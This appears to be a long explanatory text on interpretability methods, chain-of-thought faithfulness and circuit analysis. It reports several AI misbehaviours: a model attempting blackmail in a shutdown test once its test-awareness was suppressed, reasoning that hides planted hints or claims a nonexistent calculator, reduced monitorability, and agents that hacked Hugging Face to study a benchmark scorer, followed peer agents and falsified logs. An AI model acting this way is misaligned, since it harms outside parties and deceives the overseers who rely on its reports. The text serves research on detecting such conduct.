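Philosophers have many theories of what makes an internal state represent a particular thing. Chalmers finds two principles in most of them. According to the information principle, a state represents X if it correlates with X under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system learned. According to the use principle, a state represents X if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. Researchers rely on the information principle when they label an internal feature by the texts that activate it, and on the use principle when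 they steer a model with the feature to see what changes.

Finding information in a state does not show that the state affects the model's behaviour, since a feature the model doesn't use can carry information too. Even when a state does affect behaviour, that effect often doesn't settle what the state represents. Suppose raising a feature's activation makes the assistant ask for confirmation. The feature might represent that the number has changed, that the invoice is forged or that the employee likes to be consulted, or it might only be a tendency to ask questions.

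Chalmers's example of a method that relies almost wholly on use is causal tracing. Kevin Meng and colleagues applied it to the language model GPT-J in 2022. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model continued with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced this answer, then restored the original activity in one place at a time to see which restorations brought "Paris" back. Certain activity in the middle layers was especially important. They then edited the model there so that it produced "Rome", and it also began advising people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

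Later work found this apparent change of belief to be fragile. The edited model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences. The edit may therefore have changed something narrower than a belief, such as what the model produces after the tower's name.

According to Chalmers, theories increasingly combine the two principles, information and use. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for these concepts but often leaves several interpretations open.

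### Probes for whole propositions

Researchers can also train probes, the classifiers that work directly on a network's activity, to detect whether a proposition is true. In a simple form, a probe computes

probability that the proposition is true = σ(w · x + c)

where x is the activity, training sets w and c, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, a board game with black and white pieces, and then trained probes to determine from the network's activity what was on each square. A probe could tell, for instance, whether there was a black piece on e4. This shows that the network's activity contains information about the square. But the moves played so far determine the whole board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from a record of the moves alone, even if the network never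 did.

The researchers therefore changed the network's activity to correspond to a white piece on e4, and its moves became more appropriate to a white piece there. The probe had given evidence that the activity contained information about the square, and this result is evidence that the network uses that information. Together they make a good case that the network represents what is on the square.

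One can train a probe for each of the 64 squares on an Othello board, but a language model might represent far too many things for that approach to work. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by building propositions out of parts. One probe detects names in a text, such as Greg, and another detects countries, such as Italy. A third uses the kind of tags that Feng and Steinhardt had found to determine which name the model has bound to which country. The output is a list of propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". With 100 names and 50 countries, there are 5,000 such propositions, but the probes need only recognise 150 items and the connections between them.

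The method can still detect only the kinds of proposition that someone has built probes for, so it cannot find unexpected ones. Researchers also need to know whether each proposition is true in their training examples, which is easy to check on a game board and much harder in ordinary correspondence.

The truth is also a poor guide to a model's beliefs when the model is wrong. Suppose the assistant misreads a 1 as a 7 and treats two matching numbers as different. Its question makes sense only given that mistake, so a log has to include the false proposition. A probe trained on cases the model gets right may detect either what is true or what the model believes, and researchers need cases where the two differ to find out which. Goals are even harder to detect, because it is not obvious how to train a probe for them without independent information about what they are.

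### Reasons as vectors

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) gives a mathematical account of what it means for part of a network to favour a proposition. It starts from a set of possible worlds, which are situations the network could face, such as images paired with their correct labels. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. A belief assigns a probability to every world, and a reason is a list of numbers, one per world, showing how strongly the reason favours that world.

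A neuron's reasons vector is simply its activation in each world. If b is the probability of each world beforehand and x is the reasons vector, then

new probability of A = (sum of eˣ × b over the worlds where A is true) ÷ (sum of eˣ × b over all worlds)

The strength with which the neuron favours A is half the natural logarithm of the change in A's odds, where the odds are the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false:

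strength = ½ × ln(new odds of A ÷ old odds of A)

Suppose there are two equally probable worlds. The account numbers differ in the first and match in the second, and a neuron's activation is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The new probability that they differ is

e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁻¹) = 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 0.37) ≈ 0.88

The odds were 1 and are now e², or about 7.4, so the strength is ½ × 2 = 1. The neuron's strength for the proposition that the numbers match is −1, so it counts against that proposition. To interpret a group of neurons, we add their vectors. Two neurons like this one give (2, −2), which raises the probability to about 0.98.

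Under this approach, a neuron can favour several propositions to different degrees, which suits neurons that take part in many concepts. Computing a neuron's vector requires only running the network, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to be trained.

### Flipping digits and film reviews

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on LeNet, a small network that recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. They used 1,024 labelled images as worlds and gave them equal probability. Neurons in the early layers favoured or opposed particular digits only weakly, and those in later layers did so more strongly. They then intervened on a layer of 128 neurons in two ways. Here a is a neuron's current activation and m its average:

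| Images | Neurons changed | New activation | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show digit d | The 20 that most strongly oppose d | m − 3a | The network no longer answers d | 100% for every digit except 1 |
| Show another digit | The 20 that most strongly favour d | m − 5a | The network answers d | About 60%, except for 3, 4 and 9 |

Subtracting a multiple of the current activation pushes each neuron in the opposite direction. Stopping the network from giving the right answer is fairly easy, since forcing any 20 of 128 neurons to unusual values might do so. A comparison with 20 random neurons would show how much the choice of neurons mattered. The second result is more impressive because the network had to give one particular wrong answer, which a random disturbance would produce only about one time in ten.

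Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a network to have stronger reasons, by rewarding it when each output neuron strongly favoured its own digit. The success rate for the second kind of intervention rose to between 60% and 80% for all digits. The network also classified 44.6% of images correctly under one kind of deliberately misleading noise, compared with 27.1% for an ordinary network. An alternative training objective raised the intervention success rate above 90% for every digit except 2, but did not give the same protection against noise.

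The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on sentences from film reviews. They identified the neurons that most strongly favoured positive or negative sentiment, then changed ten of them in the last layer while the model classified new sentences. This flipped 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones. The model answered with words when the researchers identified the neurons but with letters when they tested them, so the neurons did more than promote the words "positive" and "negative". However, after the last layer the model does little except convert its activity into scores for tokens. The test therefore shows that these neurons influence the answer, but reveals much less about how the model assessed the review.

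### Does a neuron that favours a proposition hold a reason?

In Hornischer and Leitgeb's account, the neuron supplies a reason that an agent could use to update its beliefs. The neuron itself holds no reasons or beliefs. One could also calculate a reasons vector for a barometer, because its readings favour the proposition that a storm is coming, even though the barometer itself has no reason to expect one.

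The calculation also uses only the neuron's activation in each world and ignores where its output goes, so a neuron with no outgoing connections could still have a high strength. Even for a connected neuron, the strength partly depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. LeNet's hidden layer sets negative activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so doubling all of a neuron's incoming weights, including its constant term, and halving all its outgoing weights would not change the network's answers. But the neuron's vector might change from (2, 0) to (4, 0), which would double its strength from 1 to 2.

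The choice of worlds also matters. If the invoices in the sample with a changed number are exactly those with an unfamiliar layout, then "the number has changed" and "the layout is unfamiliar" are true in the same worlds, so they count as one proposition and every neuron favours both equally. Adding invoices that have only one of the two properties would separate them.

Interventions provide the missing evidence that a network uses its neurons' activity. If changing the neurons that favour a digit makes the network answer with that digit, then the network is, at least loosely speaking, treating their activity as evidence about the image, and it seems fair to say that it has a reason for its classification. This is a reason for a belief. A neuron that favours "the number has changed" would not by itself give the assistant a reason to ask a question, because the assistant would also need a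 goal that asking would serve. Reason logging would require something like a network of reasons that people could understand, which Hornischer and Leitgeb leave to future work.

### Translating activity into sentences

Another approach is to have a language model describe a model's internal activity in ordinary English. Researchers have trained models to do this using questions about another model's activity that the researchers could already answer, for instance because the answer was in the other model's instructions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that this restricts the training to what researchers can find out another way. They developed a method that does not need known answers.

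A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the model's activity at one token and one layer, and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. If h is the original activity, training makes the average of

|h − rebuilt h|²

as small as possible. A good description, by this standard, is one from which the reconstructor can recover h. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models explained between 60% and 80% of the variance in activity.

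This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the sentences "the number has changed" and "the number is the same" wherever it used them, and the reconstructor swapped them back before using them. The reconstructions would be just as good, but those descriptions would be false. To keep the descriptions meaningful, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text. During the main training, they also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from how it wrote after that first stage.

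The verbaliser's descriptions can still include invented details. For the poem about the carrot, it mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that specific details are often wrong while the general theme is right, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They therefore look for themes and check them by other means.

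The descriptions at the end of the poem's first line suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit", as Lindsey and colleagues had found in an earlier model. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and added the difference between the results to the model's activity. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

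The descriptions have also led to discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. The faulty data independently support the explanation and are a structuring cause in Dretske's sense.

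### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a sentence contains enough information to identify a state. The sentence may still be wrong about what the state does. For example, a description of the invoice could mention fraud because texts of that kind often involve fraud. Mentioning it could help the reconstructor even if the assistant asked its question for a different reason.

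Šekrst and Geld also question what the interventions show. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's choices changed accordingly. They took this as evidence that the description revealed what the model believed about the rewards. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally represent the instructions or be a tendency towards a certain output, since either would respond to the edit in the same way.

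The swapped sentences show that the objection to reconstruction as a test is correct. Those who object to the interventions accept that the state affects the model's choice and that its content matters. They dispute only which attitude the model has. Changing the situation could help resolve this. If the state represents a belief about rewards, editing it should also change what the model does when it must choose a number for someone who wants to avoid rewards. If the state is merely a tendency to output odd numbers, the model would output odd numbers in both cases.

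*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how much information the descriptions contain, using texts that included English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. The open model Qwen3-8B had to identify attributes such as the writer's native language, either from the text or from descriptions of its own activity at four to eight places in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of wording the question. The descriptions therefore contain information that the model does not give when asked directly. However, the verbaliser, like a powerful probe, may have learned to make an inference that the original model never makes.

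*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model still works on versions of that model that have had light additional training, with little loss in explained variance. A company that regularly updates its assistant may therefore be able to reuse the same autoencoder.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a simpler method that produces words instead of sentences. For each layer, they calculate how a slight change in the model's activity would affect its final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts. The result is a table of numbers, J, for each layer. If h is the activity at one token and W the model's final conversion into scores, then, leaving out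 a rescaling step,

word scores = W × J × h

The highest-scoring words are those the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model could put into words in many contexts, whereas an attribution graph measures effects on a single prompt.

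They tested it on the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" was among the top words, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the model's activity along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

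The direction for "ant" might have contained some of the answer "6", in which case the swap would have bypassed the reasoning. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate word with swapping the answer directly. The first swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the intermediate word to work out the answer.

The method also found something close to a choice of strategy. The prompt gave the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and stated that the last one had made it either "happy" or "sad". The model then had to repeat that choice or switch. In the happy version, the top words included "repeat" and the model chose A. In the sad version, they included "switch" and it chose B. Exchanging these directions between the two versions reversed both choices. A reason log could record the sad version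 as a goal of switching, supported by the judgement that the last choice turned out badly, but the swap tests only the step from the strategy to the choice.

### Present but unused, used but absent

Gurnee and colleagues also found a clear case in which a model represented information that it didn't use for some tasks. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish with one of several tasks, and "Spanish" was among the top words about equally often across the tasks. They then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Results for eight passages followed the same pattern.

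A log that listed "this passage is in Spanish" for every task would accurately record what the model represented. But that representation would be a reason for the model's answer about the author and apparently not for the language of its continuation, which must have depended on other activity.

In another case, the model used information about line length that the lens did not detect. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, yet no numbers appeared among the lens's top words. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke lines.

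Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models can report and flexibly use a small set of representations, while a much larger amount of automatic processing happens outside that set. They compare the set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information widely available in the human brain. A thought logger based on the lens would miss the automatic processing. They warn that a harmful behaviour might also escape detection if training had made it automatic enough.

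### From words to reasons

The lens has a direction only for words that form a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two words that a person must connect. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that scores longer expressions against the model's activity. To test whether the ranking of candidate expressions depends on that activity, the method includes a check that swaps the activity while keeping the candidates fixed.

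Longer expressions would still not be propositions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the model's representations as a "bag of concepts". The words "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from the judgement that spiders have eight legs or from the question of whether they do. Chalmers's objection to lists of features therefore applies here, even though the words have passed a demanding test of use.

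In one of their safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. The top words included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 180 runs the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them its written reasoning described the situation as a test. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

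The model therefore seems to have behaved well partly because it recognised that the situation was artificial. This was not the only reason, since it still refused in the great majority of runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. But the words do not show exactly what the model had recognised. "These emails are fake", "this company is fictional" and "someone is testing me" would all activate some of them, yet they support different predictions. A model that refrains because the emails are fake might blackmail an executive once it finds genuine evidence, even if it knows that someone is watching, whereas one that refrains because it is being tested would behave well until it believed that the test was over.

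## Does the model's own account explain what it did?

We can't tell from the words "fake" and "fictional" what Sonnet 4.5 had recognised in the blackmail test. A sentence makes a complete claim, so when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts, it seems to supply the explanation that a list of features lacks.

Suppose the assistant writes this before it replies about the invoice: "The account number on the invoice doesn't match the one on file. Perhaps the supplier has changed banks, but a fraudster could also have altered the invoice. I should ask before I pay." The wording marks attitudes as well as propositions. The first sentence states a fact, "perhaps" introduces a possibility, and the last sentence expresses an intention. The steps are also in order, and each gives a reason for the next. Chalmers assesses chains of thought as one method for finding out a model's attitudes.

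This text also has a causal role that an outsider's explanation would not have, because every token the model writes becomes part of its input. If q is the prompt, r the written working and a the answer, the model draws its answer from

P(a | q, r)

so a change in r can change a. But q is still there too. The model can attend directly to the invoice and ask its question whatever the working says. The working is also an output of the model, so something inside the model produced it, and that may not appear in the text.

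### Working and justification

If the employee asks the assistant afterwards why it didn't pay, the reply can't have influenced that decision, though it may still explain it correctly. Working that comes before an answer can also be a justification, if the model would have given the same answer without it. The order of the text therefore doesn't show whether the answer depended on the working.

Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 whether Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and then compared the answers. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. How much an answer depends on the reasoning varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a result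 for arithmetic may not hold for tasks involving invoices.

These results can be ambiguous. Suppose researchers edit the assistant's working to say that the account numbers match. If the assistant now pays, its decision depended on the written comparison. If it still asks, it may have ignored the working, or it may have reread the invoice and noticed the mistake. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also cites Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), who object that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally.

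Evidence from inside a model can show that its later explanation named a step that helped produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku answered "visual disturbances", then explained that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The attribution graph contained features for preeclampsia between the symptoms and the answer. When the researchers inhibited these features, Haiku's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of another illness it had represented.

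In another case, Haiku recommended asking a breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain. It wrote that the answer would help distinguish between diagnoses and that chest pain could signal a life-threatening condition. The graph contained features for two heart conditions, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Haiku had compared how likely chest pain was in each, or whether the danger to life had influenced its recommendation. Both are good reasons to ask about chest pain, but nobody has shown that Haiku recommended the question because of them.

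### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written account omits an influence by adding a known influence to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues did so in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. In one experiment, the prompt began with several solved multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A) to the next question, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Across 13 tasks, biases of this kind reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

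Those models are now long out of date, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models that did have such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and GPQA, a set of harder science questions. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint. There were six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. They then looked at the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer to the suggested one. Leaving out a correction for chance, they calculated

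score = switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Only the hint differed between the two versions of a question, so there was good evidence that it had influenced the answer, but in most cases someone reading the reasoning would not have known.

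A separate study of DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models found them substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* notes that this study used only MMLU questions and only hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone's opinion. The study's result is compatible with Anthropic's, because a model that acknowledges 39% of hints may still be much more faithful than its predecessors.

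*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar problems without artificial, planted hints. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, supporting each answer with a different line of reasoning. If a model regularly adjusts its arguments to reach "yes", a preference for that answer explains its behaviour better than the arguments do, although a single contradiction could be a recall error. Reasoning models were generally more faithful on this test, but not entirely.

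### What the omission of a hint shows

The scores depend partly on who or what judges the reasoning. Suppose 100 answers switch to the one the professor favours. In 20 cases the model writes that the professor's opinion decided its answer, and in another 30 it only mentions the opinion. A strict judge would report that the model acknowledged the influence in 20% of cases, and a generous one would report 50%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, which examines the classifiers that make such judgements.

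Many reasoning models write a long draft before a shorter reply, and users often see only the reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examines how the two differ in models whose parameters are public. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the drafts may be more faithful than the replies. A user who reads only the reply could therefore get a less accurate explanation than a developer who reads the draft.

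A more basic dispute is whether leaving out a hint makes an account unfaithful at all. Suppose a model is undecided between two answers, finds a good argument for one, and a professor's opinion, given as a hint, leads it to choose that answer. If its reasoning gives the argument but omits the professor's opinion, the account is accurate but incomplete. But if the model would have found an equally confident argument for whichever answer the professor favoured, the argument did not determine the choice, and presenting it as the reason is misleading. A low score in a hint experiment is consistent with either case.

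To tell whether a model's argument helps produce its answer or only justifies it, one can change which answer the hint suggests. If the argument changes to support every suggested answer, it is probably a justification. If the model doesn't switch to suggested answers that its argument counts against, the argument helps determine the answer.

### A cosine and a sum

Lindsey and colleagues ran this test on Haiku and also traced the steps inside it. Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It cannot calculate this cosine, at least not directly. The user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. In its working, Haiku gave the cosine as about 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, which produced the user's answer.

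The attribution graph indicated that Haiku had got 0.8 from the user's 4 and from the 5 by which it was about to multiply:

as written: 0.8 × 5 = 4

as computed: 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

When the researchers inhibited the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, Haiku's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, Haiku's working consistently ended at the new answer. The correct value is about 0.76, not 0.8, if the angle is in radians, so someone who only glanced at the working might have noticed nothing wrong.

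Haiku's working was faithful on a very similar problem with the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine. The graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing. In a third case, Haiku had to find the cosine without a suggested answer and claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation there but acknowledge that their method could have missed one.

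They also had a good idea of what to look for in these examples, which an auditor usually would not. And the graph did not explain why Haiku used the user's answer, because it takes the model's attention as given. Haiku may have been trying to please the user, or it may have treated the answer as good evidence, and the experiments do not show which.

Haiku also misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. It had used one path for the rough total and another for the last digit, but when a user asked how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues repeated the tracing with this conversation as the prompt and found the same two paths.

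"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that the mismatch comes from how Haiku learned. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, most of which presumably describe the method taught in schools. It learned to add through parameter adjustments that made its answers more accurate. Neither process required the explanation to match the method. Haiku's account is partly right, since a 6 and a 9 did determine the final 5, but it describes how people add, and Haiku would probably have given it whichever method it had used.

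### Comparing written steps with traced ones

Each attribution graph explains only one token, so tracing a long chain of thought by hand would take too much work. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) automate the comparison between the chain of thought and the model's internal computation, and reduce the amount of tracing, in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*.

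Their method goes through the working sentence by sentence and selects a few important tokens in each. It looks for places where the model was uncertain what to write, then replaces the token there and lets the model finish the sentence again. A token's necessity is high if this changes the meaning of the sentence or the model's later predictions. With both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1 and a constant β,

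importance = necessity × (1 + β × uncertainty)

The method then traces a small circuit for each sentence, using only the selected tokens, and a second neural network compresses the circuit into a list of numbers. To represent the sentence as written, the method averages the model's activity over all its tokens at a middle layer. This gives two diagrams of the whole chain, one built from circuits and one from sentences. In both, arrows connect each sentence to the next and to later sentences that resemble it. The method rates the reasoning as more likely to be unfaithful when the distance between the two diagrams is greater.

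Shen and colleagues report better results than existing detectors on four datasets. But the people or programs that labelled these datasets had to rely on observable signs of unfaithfulness, since nobody knows the models' true internal reasoning. A good result therefore shows agreement with those labels. The comparison also represents the written text by the model's own activity, which may not match what a human reader takes the sentences to mean. A large distance could lead an auditor to suspect Haiku's working on the cosine, but the auditor would still have to find out that the model had divided 4 by 5.

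### When the model has to write its working

An account that leaves something out can still be very informative. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argue this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a reply to the hint experiments that was published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They point out that the usual hints are so easy to use that a model can copy the professor's answer without writing anything about it. When they used hints that required a complicated calculation, the models almost always wrote it out, which revealed that they were using the hint.

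A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps before it produces the next token. If a task requires more steps, some of the intermediate results have to pass through the text. The assistant probably doesn't need written working to compare two account numbers, so it could make the comparison and then give some other reason for its question. But it could hardly match three months of part-payments to 40 invoices and reach the right total without written working, so the employee can learn much more from the working in that case. The working may still omit why the assistant decided to check the payments at all.

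Training can make written reasoning more useful to a reader. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a small experiment that trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on 800 MMLU questions with planted cues. On 800 test questions, the score of a monitor reading the model's reasoning rose from 0.47 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The result comes from a single training run. Because the test questions also contained planted cues, it does not show that the model would reveal other kinds of influence.

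Monitorability is how easily a reader can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It differs from faithfulness because everything a model writes can be accurate and still omit the one fact a monitor needs. Monitorability can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo reports that the more detailed system card calls the decrease "substantial", and The Stack quotes the card's finding that monitorability was significantly lower for most output lengths.

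OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that in its other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. It also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside apparently unrelated text. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument about written working. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their chains of thought. A company that changes the model behind its assistant can't assume that the new model's reasoning is as informative as the old one's.

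### Attributing a motive to the Hugging Face agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The Decoder reported OpenAI's initial explanation that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion the following month.

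Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their main records were over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. From these they inferred that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the benchmark's automated scorer rather than to steal answers.

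The inference depends on what the agents believed. Many were confident, correctly, that faults in the benchmark had made their tasks impossible. They already had a way to produce the answers the benchmark required, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check this. A false belief explains much of what the agents did, and an account that included only true facts about the scorer would leave their behaviour hard to understand.

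METR's explanation also fits the agents' behaviour better than the earlier one. Agents seeking only answers would have had little reason to continue once they could produce them, but these agents kept looking for information about the scorer. This evidence doesn't depend on any one agent's stated reasoning being accurate. One of the main coordinating agents seemed to stop pursuing the attack when others found no sign that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its task. That would also support METR's account, but the transcript ends shortly afterwards, and METR notes that the agent may have stopped for another reason.

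The roughly 700 agents that took part may not all have shared the motive for the attack as a whole. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher noted that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they were willing to join, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

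The word "seemed" in METR's conclusion reflects uncertainty. Most of the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. These assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR could not rule out that the assistants lied. Many transcripts were also missing some of an agent's activity, and about 7% contained small falsified records of actions. The agents showed no comparable interest in altering their chains of thought, which is some reason to trust those more. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

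Researchers could test the proposed motive more directly by putting the same model in the same situation, telling it exactly how the scorer works, and seeing whether it still tries to break in. If the motive was to get information about the scorer, the attempts should stop. METR could not run any experiment on the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

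## How can an explanation be tested for faithfulness and completeness?

METR could not experiment on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Researchers who still have the model they want to explain can switch off its parts, or replace their activity, and see what changes. The most detailed tests of this kind concern circuits, for which "faithful" and "complete" have narrower meanings than usual:

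- A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model when researchers disable everything else.
- It is complete if it contains every part that the model uses for the task.
- It is minimal if it contains no part that is irrelevant to the task.

Wang and colleagues formulated these criteria in 2022 to check their explanation of how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, picks the right name in a sentence. The model is tiny by current standards, but other researchers have examined its circuit for this task so often that the circuit has become a standard test case.

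### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this kind. Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Three of the groups carry out the main steps:

1. Duplicate token heads, at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before.
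2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") use this information to turn the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. Experiments that altered these two signals separately showed that the position had the greater effect, which a list such as "Mary, John, repeated name" could not have shown.

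To measure performance, the researchers subtracted the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. The average difference, F, was 3.56 for the whole model. They disabled every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to pick but keeps the information that a name should come next. With only the circuit's heads working normally, F fell by 0.46, to 87% of the whole model's value.

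The MLP layers kept running throughout this test. When the researchers disabled all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

### Backup parts

Switching off all the name mover heads at once reduced F by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these backup heads and suspect they developed because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any one part.

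The name mover heads do most of the copying when nobody interferes, so the 5% drop alone understates how much they matter. Backups also allow a circuit to be faithful but incomplete. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer, either of which is enough, and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A circuit that contains only the first route scores 1, just as the whole model does. Their scores differ only if we remove the first route from both, because the circuit then scores 0 while the model still scores 1 by the second route.

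The test for completeness generalises this. If C is the circuit, M the whole model and K any set of parts within the circuit, then

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

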